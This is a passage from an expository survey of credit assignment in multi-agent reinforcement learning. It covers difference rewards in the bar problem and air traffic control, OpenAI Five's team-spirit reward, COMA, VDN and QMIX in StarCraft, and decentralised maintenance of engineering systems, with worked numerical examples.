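These results are strong evidence that noise matters in this model, since the team reward and the difference reward rank an agent's choices identically and the learning method was the same for both. But the bar is an unusually favourable case for the difference reward. The designers know the exact formula for G, and an agent can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, while the team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights. In the rover problem, each rover would need to know where all the others are. Designers who lack a formula for G have to estimate the subtracted term, as in the air traffic case.

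The group also tested the method on simulated packet routing, which is closer to a real system of systems. In conventional routing, each router sends its packets by the path that looks shortest, regardless of the congestion this causes for others. Wolpert and Tumer report that learning routers with difference rewards had significantly better throughput than routers that knew the true shortest paths at every moment. Tumer and Agogino later reported that the method improved routing by a factor of three. These results all come from one research group's simulations and would be more convincing if others had repeated them.

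### When the others copy

Calculating a difference reward means removing an agent from the record and leaving everyone else's actions unchanged, without predicting how the others would have behaved in its absence. Wolpert and his colleagues consider this a great strength because the calculation requires no model of how the system works. Keeping the others' actions fixed does little harm in the bar problem, because agents influence each other only indirectly, through small effects on each other's rewards.

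The leader-follower experiment tested what happens when agents influence each other directly. Each leader chose a night, and its two followers had to attend on the same night regardless of their own choices. G was the sum of the scores of all the groups of three, and a table listed the score for every combination of nights within a group. The table had to include combinations that never occurred, such as a leader on Monday with followers on Tuesday, because calculating the difference reward might require their scores.

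A simplified version of an example from Wolpert and Tumer shows the problem. Suppose there are only two nights, 0 and 1, and let R₁₁₁ be the score when the leader and both followers attend on night 1. Let R₁₁₁ = 1 and R₀₀₀ = 0, so the leader should choose night 1. Let R₀₁₁ = 3 be the score for the impossible combination of the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. The calculation uses night 0 as the default action.

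If the leader chooses night 1, its followers come too and the group scores 1. The calculation then moves the leader to night 0 but leaves the followers on night 1, which gives a hypothetical score of 3. The leader's reward is 1 − 3 = −2. If it chooses night 0, the actual and hypothetical scores are both R₀₀₀, so its reward is 0. The leader therefore learns to choose night 0, and the group gets the lower of its two possible scores.

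The proof of alignment does not apply here because the subtracted term now depends on the leader's choice. That term includes the followers' positions, which the leader determines. It is 3 if the leader chooses night 1 and 0 if the leader chooses night 0.

In the experiment, the researchers chose a table of scores that would cause this failure. When the calculation treated leaders and followers separately, the leaders drove G to its minimum by pursuing their difference rewards. Random groups of three did hardly any better, with totals that started low and fell further.

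### Repair by regrouping

The fix was to treat a leader and its followers as one unit with a shared reward. Removing all three together gives a reward of R₁₁₁ − R₀₀₀ = 1 for night 1 and R₀₀₀ − R₀₀₀ = 0 for night 0, so the leader learns to choose night 1.

The researchers did not tell the system who followed whom. Agents began in random groups, and after 500 weeks a program examined the attendance records and grouped the three agents whose choices were most correlated. G then jumped to its maximum. In another test, the researchers generated the tables of scores at random and regrouped the agents after 2,000 weeks. Performance dipped briefly and then rose to the maximum, but it stayed at its earlier level when the agents were not regrouped.

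The correlations needed for this repair were easy to find in this experiment because the program was given the group size, which was always three, and followers copied their leaders perfectly. In a real system, two depots might be busy on the same days because of the weather, without either affecting the other. Two depots might also influence each other in a way that takes weeks to appear in the records.

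If the designers are unsure whom an agent influences, making the group too large is safer for alignment than making it too small. Wolpert and Tumer prove that the reward stays aligned as long as the group contains everything that the agent's action affects. But each extra member adds noise. If the group contains every agent, the subtracted term is a constant, and the difference reward is the team reward minus that constant.

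The team reward would have ranked the leader's choices correctly from the start, since it is higher for night 1 than for night 0. It stays aligned however the agents influence each other, so it remains attractive when a system is small or poorly understood. A difference reward is usually much easier to learn from, but the designers have to know or find out which agents react to which others.

### What alignment guarantees

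A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no agent can increase its reward by changing only its own action. If all the rewards are aligned, no agent can raise G this way either, because any change that raised G would also raise that agent's reward.

A game is an exact potential game if one function, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The proof above shows that difference rewards turn the agents' problem into such a game, with G as the potential. Team rewards do the same. If the agents have finitely many actions and change them one at a time, each only when the change raises its own reward, then G rises at every step and the process must stop. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, so at least one always exists. Equal shares also have an equilibrium in the bar problem, close to the even split, but it need not have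 a high G.

This equilibrium need not be the best joint outcome. Wolpert (2003) explains in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that no agent can raise G by changing its action alone, but G could still rise if several agents changed together. Suppose two parcel depots can each use crates or pallets. G is 5 if both use crates, 8 if both use pallets, and 2 if they differ, because someone then has to repack everything. If both use crates, either depot would lower G by switching alone, so aligned rewards give neither a reason to switch.

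In the bar problem, agents with aligned rewards cannot get stuck at an inferior equilibrium. The formula for a night's value implies that they can only settle with six visitors on each of six nights and everyone else on the seventh. The experiments therefore could not show how often such agents get stuck in problems that do have inferior equilibria.

Alignment also concerns one change at a time, whereas the agents in the bar all choose at once. If a good night has only five visitors, a sixth raises G by about 0.03. But if fifty agents from the crowded night all switch to it, they overcrowd it, even though each would have been right to go alone. Randomness in the agents' choices probably helped, since it made them less likely to move together.

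An aligned reward also doesn't protect the other agents' interests. In the best arrangement, 36 agents have an equal share of 0.37 each and 132 have practically nothing, which is less than the 0.018 that everyone gets from an even split. This is still a success because G measures only the total. If the agents were people, or depots with separate owners, the 132 would have good reason to refuse this arrangement.

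## Air traffic: estimating one agent's contribution

In the bar problem, an agent could compute its difference reward from a formula and the attendance on its own night. Air traffic has no such formula, and nobody can rerun an afternoon over Ohio to see how traffic would have flowed without an order to slow one stream of aircraft. Designers who want to use difference rewards there have to estimate that outcome.

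*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested ways to estimate one agent's contribution in FACET, a NASA simulator that the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry also use. FACET moves aircraft along their flight plans and counts how many are in each sector, a block of airspace with an official capacity. Each agent is assigned to a fix, a point on the map that flight plans pass through, and sets the distance that aircraft must keep from one another as they approach it. In heavy traffic, wider spacing slows the flow of aircraft, which reduces crowding in the sectors ahead but delays more flights.

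Each agent is assigned to a fix rather than to an aircraft, which would have been the more obvious choice. A fix stays in one place, so its agent can match its orders to their results, and controllers could use its advice without changing their procedures. The United States has over 40,000 flights a day, and an agent for each aircraft would have had too little experience to learn from.

### Delay and congestion

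The system measure combines two penalties:

G = −[(1 − α)B + αC]

B is the penalty for delay, C is the penalty for congestion, and α sets the balance between them. Tumer and Agogino used α = 0.5 in most of their tests.

To define lateness, they ran the traffic without any control and noted when most aircraft had left each congested sector. An aircraft still there after that time adds to B at every time step, and adds more at each step than at the last. If the steps are minutes, an aircraft that stays ten minutes too long adds 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 to B, and one that stays twenty minutes too long adds 210, almost twice as much as two ten-minute delays combined.

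Whenever a sector holds more aircraft than its capacity, C increases by:

50 × exp(0.3 × number of aircraft over capacity)

The penalty is about 224 points per time step for five excess aircraft and about 1,004 for ten. Spreading the same excess over twice as many time steps therefore cuts the total penalty by more than half.

The measure leaves out fairness. Tumer and Agogino acknowledge that minimising total delay may disadvantage particular regions or airlines. An airline whose hub lies behind a busy fix could face long delays every day even as G improved.

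The delay to aircraft at an agent's own fix would be a poor reward because wider spacing can only increase it, while the benefit comes in a sector further along the route. Every agent would therefore learn to order no extra spacing, which in these tests leaves a sector far over capacity. Congestion alone is just as bad a reward. When Tumer and Agogino set α to 1, every method brought the congestion penalty to zero by ordering such wide spacing that no traffic got through.

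### Estimating the missing run

Computing the exact difference reward requires one simulation with all the agents' orders, then another for each agent with its order replaced by a default. With 20 agents, that makes 21 runs for every learning step.

Tumer and Agogino found a way to avoid the extra runs. FACET takes seconds to work out how many aircraft are in each sector, but calculating the penalties from those counts takes microseconds. An agent therefore only needs to estimate, from past runs, what the counts would have been without its order.

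Suppose a sector has a capacity of 17. In past runs, it held an average of 14 aircraft at five o'clock when the agent ordered wide spacing and 18 when it ordered none, so the order seems to remove four. In today's run, the agent orders wide spacing and the sector holds 16. Without the order, it would probably have held 16 − 14 + 18 = 20, which is three over capacity. The agent gets credit for avoiding that penalty. In symbols:

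Dᵢ ≈ G(k) − G(k − k̄(zᵢ) + k̄(cᵢ))

Here k is today's count, k̄(zᵢ) is the average count in past runs where agent i took the same action as today, and k̄(cᵢ) is the average in runs where it took the default action. Another version replaces k̄(cᵢ) with the average over all past runs, which draws on more data.

The estimate is right only if the other agents choose their actions independently of agent i, so that their effects average out, and if agent i's order removes the same number of aircraft whatever the others do. The second condition is roughly true if each aircraft passes through only one agent's fix.

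The main comparison had 20 agents and 300 aircraft, with 200 aircraft heading for one congested area and 100 for another in a different part of the country. The scores below are averages over 30 trials, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Method | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Mean G |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated difference reward, average over all runs | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Estimated difference reward, average for the default | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
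| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random settings | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With the same number of simulator runs, the estimated rewards cut the penalty by more than 40 per cent compared with the team reward. The exact reward did worse than the estimates because computing it used up the runs in only 100 learning steps. With 21 times as many runs, it scored about 13 points better than the best estimate, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Early in training, when the agents had few past runs to average, the estimates were no better than the team reward.

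These scores are for the best set of orders each method found, which made the comparison with random settings fair. A system that had to use whatever orders its agents currently preferred might do worse.

The ranking of the rewards stayed much the same with 50 agents. In separate tests in *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino (2008) let 40 agents hold aircraft on the ground or reroute them instead of spacing them out. They report up to 80 per cent less congestion with difference rewards than with the team reward. The team reward did especially badly with ground holds. If every agent orders the same hold, the congestion just happens later, so the value of one agent's order depends heavily on what the others do.

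### When two agents control the same aircraft

Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, studied traffic in which most aircraft pass through two fixes before they reach the congestion, so one agent's order can make another's redundant. Suppose four agents on the same route each divert a random half of the aircraft. Three of them leave an eighth of the traffic on the route, so the fourth can divert only about 6 per cent of the total, rather than the half we would estimate if we ignored the others.

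An invented example shows how such an error can reverse the sign of a reward. Agents A and B are on the same route into a sector with a capacity of 20 aircraft. If neither orders wider spacing, 24 aircraft arrive at the busiest time. If one or both do, 20 arrive. The penalty is 10 points for each aircraft over capacity and 20 points for each order, because an order also delays aircraft bound elsewhere. B used to give the order in a quarter of the runs but has now learned to give it in every run.

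In A's past runs, the sector held 20 aircraft whenever A gave the order. When A did not, the sector held 24 in three-quarters of the runs and 20 in the rest, an average of 23. A's order therefore seems to remove three aircraft. Today both agents give the order, so 20 aircraft arrive and G is −40, or −20 for each order. The estimated score without A's order is −20 for B's order and −30 for three aircraft over capacity, or −50 in total. A's estimated reward is −40 − (−50) = +10.

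B's order alone would have kept the count at 20, so the true score without A's order is −20. A's true difference reward is −40 − (−20) = −20.

| | A gives the order | A does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| G | −40 | −20 |
| True difference reward of A | −20 | 0 |
| Estimated difference reward of A | +10 | 0 |

A learns to keep giving the order, although G would be 20 points higher if A stopped. The average will become accurate only slowly, because A gathers new evidence only in the runs where it tries doing nothing.

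Alignment is lost here because the error is 30 points for giving the order and zero for doing nothing. If 30 points were added to both true rewards, A would receive +10 for giving the order and +30 for doing nothing. It would still learn to do nothing, even though the reward for giving the order would have the wrong sign.

Agogino and Tumer's remedy is to record the results of each combination of actions within a group. A would then find that its order removes no aircraft when B also gives one. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. If each agent has three possible actions, two agents have nine combinations and four have 81. The remedy improved performance by up to 20 per cent over methods that ignored the overlap, and its advantage grew with the size of the group. But in a test where rerouted aircraft could cause a new jam, agents that estimated the group's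 effects from past runs did no better than agents that ignored the overlap, which Agogino and Tumer attribute to inaccurate estimates. Agents rewarded using simulations of every combination did much better on the same test.

### Other ways to estimate a contribution

The choice of method depends mainly on what the designers know about the system and how many agents it has.

| Method | Extra cost per agent at each step | Information needed | Error introduced |
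|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a simulator | One run | A simulator of the whole system | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Average past runs | Very little | Past counts, the agent's past actions and the penalty formula | Bias if agents' effects overlap |
| Evaluate a known reward function again | One evaluation for each alternative action | The function, the state and all the agents' actions | None at that step, but later effects can drop out |
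| Learn the reward function | One prediction for each alternative action, plus shared training | Records of states, joint actions and rewards | Wrong predictions, especially for rare combinations |
| Divide the agents into groups | Less with smaller groups | Which agents affect each other | Effects on other groups are missing |

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Dr.Reinforce, a method for cases where the designers know the reward function. It takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the average reward over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose each. The other agents' actions stay fixed, so an agent with five possible actions needs five evaluations of the reward function, however many other agents there are.

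If the reward function is unknown, a version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a neural network to predict the team's reward from the state and all the agents' actions. Many other methods predict the sum of all future rewards, which is harder because that sum keeps changing as the agents learn. The agents need the network only during training. However, the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the network has to predict rewards for many combinations that were not in its training data.

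Castellini and colleagues prove that the network's errors do not bias learning on average. The network supplies only the subtracted term, which, as in the bar problem, does not depend on the agent's own action. This argument works for the immediate reward but has a problem with later ones, because the terms subtracted at later steps depend on states that the agent's present action may have changed.

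Suppose a depot can clear its yard today, which lowers today's team reward by 1 and raises tomorrow's by 5 whatever the depot does tomorrow. Tomorrow's comparison starts from a clear yard in both the actual and the hypothetical case, so the 5 points cancel out. The depot loses a point today and gains nothing tomorrow, so it learns not to clear the yard. This problem follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The exact reward in the air traffic tests avoids the problem because FACET reruns the whole period with one order changed.

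Grouping makes much larger systems manageable. *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem* (Curran, Agogino and Tumer, 2013) treated 35,844 aircraft as agents over a 14-hour period. Each aircraft chose a ground delay of up to ten minutes, and a scheduler then held aircraft for longer wherever a sector would otherwise have exceeded its capacity. This removed all congestion, so G only had to measure delay. But computing an exact difference reward would have required rescheduling the whole fleet once for every aircraft.

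Curran and colleagues instead grouped aircraft that used similar sectors and recalculated delays only within each group. This made the calculation up to 1,000 times faster, and the results were up to 30 per cent better than with the scheduler alone. The groups still overlapped, so each aircraft's reward missed some of the delay it caused outside its group. Fewer, larger groups gave better results but took longer.

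A hierarchy also changes what the agents at the bottom aim for. HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer (2016), in *Combining reward shaping and hierarchies for scaling to large multiagent systems*, studied up to 10,000 sensors, each with a fixed error. The goal was to switch on a set of sensors whose average error was as close to zero as possible. Each team of sensors learned to minimise its own average error, and a control agent then learned when that team should take part. This reduced the information and computation each agent needed by up to 99 per cent. But teams that minimise their own error do not always minimise the error of the whole system. For example, two equally weighted teams with errors of +0.10 and −0.10 average to zero, while two teams with errors of +0.02 each average 0.02.

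Agents that can observe only part of a system face a similar problem. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, explain that a difference reward calculated from the visible part alone is very learnable but no longer aligned. An action can raise the part of G the agent sees and lower the rest by more. Estimating the unseen part usually brings the reward closer to G but does not guarantee alignment.

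### Rerunning the simulation today

The early air traffic studies tried to avoid rerunning simulations because of the time it took. In 2007, the FACET simulator took 15 minutes to simulate a day with 60,000 flights. More recent studies rerun the simulation as part of training.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) provides the comparison with a local reward that the air traffic tests lacked. Its simulator, FLARE, can replay events to calculate what the team would have scored if one agent had not acted. The score depends on how long each part of the map burns, and lower is better. The final score was 26.6 per cent with the team reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. The study also tested a local reward for fighting nearby fire, and difference rewards beat both alternatives in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. That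 result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Road traffic researchers have used a similar method. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) reruns the simulation without one automated car and uses the change in everyone else's travel time to measure how much that car delayed them. The car's reward combines this delay with its own travel time. If the reward penalizes both equally, it is the difference reward for total travel time. With other weights, the car would be more selfish or more considerate than minimizing total travel time requires. The method still needs a separate run for each car.

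For systems with many agents, *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) calculates the next state each alternative action would have produced, then uses a trained network to estimate that state's value. The depot can then get credit for a clear yard, because the network estimates the value of the state the action leads to. The reward also depends on the network's accuracy.

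A local reward can still be better than a team reward. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones rewarded individually did better than drones that shared a reward at all five task densities. This is probably because a drone that completes a task usually helps the mission too, whereas an aircraft that avoids delay at one fix may add to congestion at the next.

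The team reward also remains in use. *Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets* (2026) gives every electric lorry the same reward, based on the fleet's progress, time, charging costs and queues. It also includes a penalty when many lorries start charging with batteries that are already fairly full.

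## Dota 2 and StarCraft: teams trained on a shared result

The air traffic agents learned from a few thousand simulator runs. Video games take much less computation to simulate, and the largest experiments on rewarding members of a team have used them. Game characters have no separate owners, so a team of characters would fail Maier's test of managerial independence, but the credit assignment problem is the same.

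### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five learning agents, beat the world champions two games to nil in a version limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the team. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes, and each copy received almost the same observations.

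The intended goal was to win, but each hero makes about 20,000 decisions before a game ends, so the developers also gave points for intermediate results, setting the weights by hand from their knowledge of the game. A hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 point for dying. The whole team gained 5 points for winning and 6 for destroying a barracks. Every reward except the one for winning shrank as the game went on, so after 40 minutes a barracks counted for about 0.8 points, compared with 5 for winning.

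These points give each hero an individual score, ρᵢ. The hero's reward mixes this score with the team's average:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρ̄ is the mean of the five scores. The weight τ, which OpenAI named "team spirit", lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 0, each hero learns from its own score alone. With τ = 1, all five receive the mean, which is a team reward.

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, and the other four gain nothing. The mean is 0.6, and the formula gives:

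| Team spirit τ | Hero that gained the gold | Each of the other four |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

The five rewards add up to 3 in both rows, so team spirit only changes how the heroes share the points.

Team spirit (τ) also changes what the heroes learn. Suppose a hero can chase a kill worth 2 points or stay to protect a teammate, who will otherwise die and lose 3 points. Chasing lowers the mean reward of the five heroes by 0.2, so it changes the hero's own reward by 2(1 − τ) − 0.2τ, which is +1.34 at a team spirit of 0.3 and +0.24 at 0.8. The hero has a reason to stay only when τ is above about 0.91.

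Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to end up with τ = 1, but found that a lower value made the learning signal less noisy early in training, when each hero still had to learn how to fight. This is the trade-off between alignment and learnability from the bar problem, and OpenAI changed the balance as training went on. In the ten-month run that produced the champion team, τ rose from 0.3 to 1. (OpenAI (2018) had described an earlier version in which it rose from 0 to 1.)

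The developers later trained a second team, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code. After 13 days they began to raise τ from 0.3 to 0.8 and planned to reach 1, but they stopped because Rerun was already winning over 98 per cent of its games against the original team. The stronger team therefore had the less aligned reward, but this is weak evidence against full sharing because the original team also had to adapt to some twenty major changes in the game and the code.

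OpenAI compared fixed values of τ in smaller runs that lasted about a week. A value of 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better, and 0.5 reached the higher skill levels in the test fastest. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later on, but these runs ended too far below expert play to test this.

### Points and wins

Even with τ = 1, the heroes learn to increase the team's points, which are only a proxy for winning. The difference showed up by accident during debugging, when someone on the project set 128 of the network's parameters to zero and the altered network won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered one. Its points were about the same, which is probably why training had not produced the improvement.

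OpenAI also tried removing the points and rewarding only the final result, so all five heroes received the same reward once, at the end of each game. The heroes learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. Some of the slowdown came from the delay in reward and would have occurred without teammates. In a one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI found that training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower than training with points.

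### Lazy agents

Most research on splitting a team reward has used battles from StarCraft, another strategy game. In these battles, each soldier or vehicle is a separate agent that sees only a circle around itself, and the game's built-in rules control the enemy.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) gave the name "lazy agent" problem to a common failure of training on a single shared reward. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the problem as one agent being active while the other is idle.

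For example, suppose one soldier has learned to win 70 per cent of battles by itself, while a second still moves almost at random. When the second soldier joins in, it gets in the way and the pair win only 60 per cent. The shared reward is higher when the second soldier stays behind, so it learns to stay behind, although two competent soldiers would win 95 per cent. The team reward ranks the second soldier's present options correctly, but the soldier would have to lower the team's win rate for a while before it could raise it.

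Sunehag and colleagues attribute laziness to partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the environment. A soldier that cannot see its teammate cannot tell whether its own actions led to a victory. The heroes in OpenAI Five shared nearly all their observations, so they were less exposed to this problem.

### COMA: comparing an action with the alternatives

A difference reward would give the idle soldier a better signal, but computing it exactly means replaying the battle without that soldier. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out that nobody can set StarCraft to an arbitrary state and replay it. The paper's method, COMA, trains a neural network called a critic to estimate what would have happened. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents and learns to predict Q, the sum of present and future team rewards.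 COMA then works as follows:

1. All the soldiers act, and the critic estimates Q for the actions they took.
2. For one soldier, the critic estimates Q for every action that soldier could have taken, with the others' actions held fixed.
3. COMA averages these estimates, weighting each action by the probability that the soldier's policy would choose it. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
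4. COMA subtracts the baseline from the estimate in step 1. If the result is positive, the soldier becomes more likely to repeat its action.

In symbols, the result for soldier i is:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ))

Here s is the situation, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other soldiers' part of it, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that soldier i chooses a′. The sum runs over all of soldier i's possible actions.

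Suppose a soldier attacks with probability 0.5 and retreats or waits with probability 0.25 each. The critic estimates Q at 10 for attacking, 6 for retreating and 4 for waiting. The baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.5, so attacking gets +2.5, retreating −1.5 and waiting −3.5. If the critic gave all three actions the same value, however high, each would get zero, so a soldier gets no credit for a victory that its teammates would have won whatever it did.

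*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting this baseline does not bias learning, for the same reason that difference rewards stay aligned.

COMA makes the same comparison as Dr.Reinforce, the method from the air traffic section, but uses Q instead of the immediate reward. Because Q includes future rewards, COMA can credit the depot that clears its yard today for a benefit tomorrow, but Q is harder to predict. Castellini (2022), in *Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that COMA has performed poorly in practice and attributes this to inaccurate critics. Castellini helped develop Dr.Reinforce as an alternative, but others have also found that COMA performs poorly. In *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019), soldiers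 that learned separately by imitating their own past successes won more StarCraft battles than soldiers trained with COMA. That comparison used COMA's published scores instead of a new run, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

### VDN and QMIX: learning how to divide the total

Sunehag and colleagues took another approach with value decomposition networks (VDN). Each agent has a network that assigns a value to each of its own actions, based on what it can observe. VDN assumes that the value of a joint action is the sum of these individual values:

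Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Training compares Q_tot with the team reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step, then adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. The training data doesn't include how much each agent contributed. If the team scores 3 points more when one soldier attacks than when it waits, the sum fits best when that soldier's value for attacking is 3 points higher than its value for waiting.

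After training, each soldier picks the action with the highest value in its own network. The sum of these values is highest when each one is highest, so the soldiers choose the joint action with the highest Q_tot without communicating.

A sum cannot express that one soldier's action matters more in some situations because of what another is doing. *QMIX* (2018) showed that agents can still choose separately under a weaker condition. QMIX combines the individual values with a mixing function that may be any shape, provided that Q_tot never falls when an individual value rises. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) states the condition as:

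∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

The mixing function is a neural network whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks set those weights according to the state of the battle, so the same soldier can count for more in one battle than in another. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, when the other agents' actions stay fixed, Q_tot ranks an agent's actions in the same order as that agent's own network does.

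The individual values are therefore aligned with Q_tot by construction. But Q_tot is only a prediction, and in some games no function of this kind can predict the results correctly.

### A game that QMIX cannot represent

Suppose two soldiers face a gun emplacement, and each can charge, shoot from a distance or wait. If both charge, they capture the gun. If only one charges, it dies. The invented team rewards are:

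| | Second charges | Second shoots | Second waits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First charges | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| First shoots | −20 | 4 | 3 |
| First waits | −20 | 3 | 2 |

The best joint action is for both soldiers to charge. But QMIX has to rank the first soldier's actions the same way whatever the second does, so some of its predictions are wrong whichever ranking it uses. If it ranks charging above shooting, it must predict that charging is at least as good when the second soldier shoots, although charging then earns −20 and shooting earns 4. If it ranks shooting above charging, it must predict that shooting is at least as good when the second soldier charges, although shooting then earns −20 and charging earns 10.

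QMIX's errors depend on the training data. If all nine combinations are equally common, the mixing function with the smallest squared error predicts −14 for every combination that includes a charge and predicts the other four correctly. Both soldiers then shoot and earn 4 instead of the 10 they would earn by charging together. Soldiers trained with VDN also shoot, because the average reward is −10 for charging and about −4.3 for shooting. QMIX could learn to prefer joint charges if they made up most of the data, but soldiers that act at random rarely charge together.

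A plain team reward has the same difficulty, because a soldier that charges while its teammate is still exploring will usually die. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested several methods on a similar problem, the Climb Game. The best joint action is worth 11, but if one agent departs from it alone, the team can receive a penalty of 30. A single program that chose both agents' actions always found the best joint action. Separate policies trained on the team reward did not find it reliably, and one such method usually converged on a joint action worth 7. A difference reward would not solve this problem either, because it ranks each agent's actions in the same order as the team reward.

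### Plain team rewards in StarCraft

In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained each StarCraft agent separately on the plain team reward, without the decomposition that had for some years seemed the natural remedy for lazy agents. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm also used to train OpenAI Five and the firefighting coordinators. This method, independent PPO (IPPO), matched or outperformed the leading joint methods in many battles. In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues reported similar results in StarCraft and several other cooperative games for MAPPO, which adds a value network that uses information about the whole team during training.

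These results are good evidence that a team of moderate size does not need an explicit division of the reward, but much weaker evidence about large systems. OpenAI Five had five agents and the standard StarCraft battles have at most 27, whereas the bar problem had 168. The team reward also worked well for small groups in the bar problem.

Suppose the team reward is the sum of n independent, equally noisy contributions, one from each agent. The random variation in the total grows with the square root of n, so an agent needs about n times as many trials to detect the effect of its own action as it would alone. Going from 5 agents to 500 would multiply the number of trials by about 100. A fleet of real depots cannot supply that many trials, but a game can, since each update of OpenAI Five used up to about three million time steps of play.

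Modern learners also receive help that the agents in the bar did not have. MAPPO's value network predicts the team's future reward from everyone's observations, and the algorithm learns from the difference between this prediction and what happened. Subtracting the prediction preserves alignment and removes the noise from good or bad starting positions, but not the noise from what teammates do next. Access to everyone's observations does not fully explain these learners' success, because IPPO did well with a value network limited to each agent's own observations.

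The original StarCraft battles were also easier than they looked. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that agents that observed little more than the time could win a fair share of battles in many scenarios, because each scenario began in much the same way every time. Success in these battles may therefore have depended less on reacting to teammates than it seemed. The group's replacement benchmark, SMACv2, varies the units' types and starting positions.

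OpenAI switched off OpenAI Five in April 2019. Researchers still use the StarCraft methods as baselines. For example, the 2026 study by Bhustali and colleagues tested VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO on the maintenance of engineering systems.

### Redundant parts and the price of decentralization

Bhustali and colleagues simulated a system of four deteriorating components, each with its own agent. At every step, an agent could inspect its component, repair it or do nothing. The agents shared the objective of minimising the total cost of inspections, repairs and the risk of system failure. The researchers varied how many components had to work for the system to work, from all four (a series system) to any one of them (a parallel system).

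They could also compute a near-optimal policy for a single central controller. The price of decentralization is the extra cost of separate agents compared with this policy:

price = (C_dec − C*) / C*

C_dec is the expected cost with separate agents, and C* is the cost with the central policy. The price averaged 0.3 per cent in the series system and rose steadily with redundancy, to 10.3 per cent in the parallel system.

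A smaller invented example shows why redundancy makes coordination harder. Two pumps each fail with probability 0.3 unless someone repairs them, a repair costs 2, and a failure of the whole system costs 40. The expected team rewards are:

| | Both repaired | One repaired | Neither repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both pumps must work | −4 | −14 | −20.4 |
| Either pump is enough | −4 | −2 | −3.6 |

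If both pumps must work, each agent should repair its pump whatever the other agent does. If one is enough, an agent should repair its pump only when the other agent does not. Because of this reversal, which also occurred with the soldiers, neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the rewards exactly. If all four combinations are equally common in training, VDN assigns repairing an average value of −3 and doing nothing −2.8, so neither agent repairs its pump. Bhustali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their simplified maintenance game.

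The results also show that sharing information is not enough to reach the best result. In one method, the agents shared everything they had observed, during and after training, but each still chose its own action. They settled for the joint action worth 7 in the Climb Game and fell short of the optimum in the parallel system.

The 10.3 per cent figure is probably optimistic for a typical training run, because it averages the best run of each algorithm. But the researchers tuned the algorithms on a system that needed three of its four components, and tuning them for the parallel system might have reduced the gap. MAPPO and IPPO also received 20 million training steps, eight times as many as the methods that can reuse old data. Even so, the separate agents consistently beat the best simple schedule of inspections and repairs that the researchers could find, so a gap of 10 per cent may be acceptable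 where a central controller is impractical.

In the parallel system, the near-optimal policy maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair and let the other two fail. The best run of one decentralised method, which cost 6.3 per cent more than the optimum, divided the work the same way, with two agents taking turns to make repairs and two doing nothing. The idle agents' inactivity saved money, so they were not lazy in the StarCraft sense. In some other runs the agents maintained only one component, which cost slightly more. The researchers could tell useful idleness from harmful idleness by comparing runs with the central policy, but they could compute that policy only for systems of up to four components.

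## Traffic signals: a local reward with a network-wide guarantee

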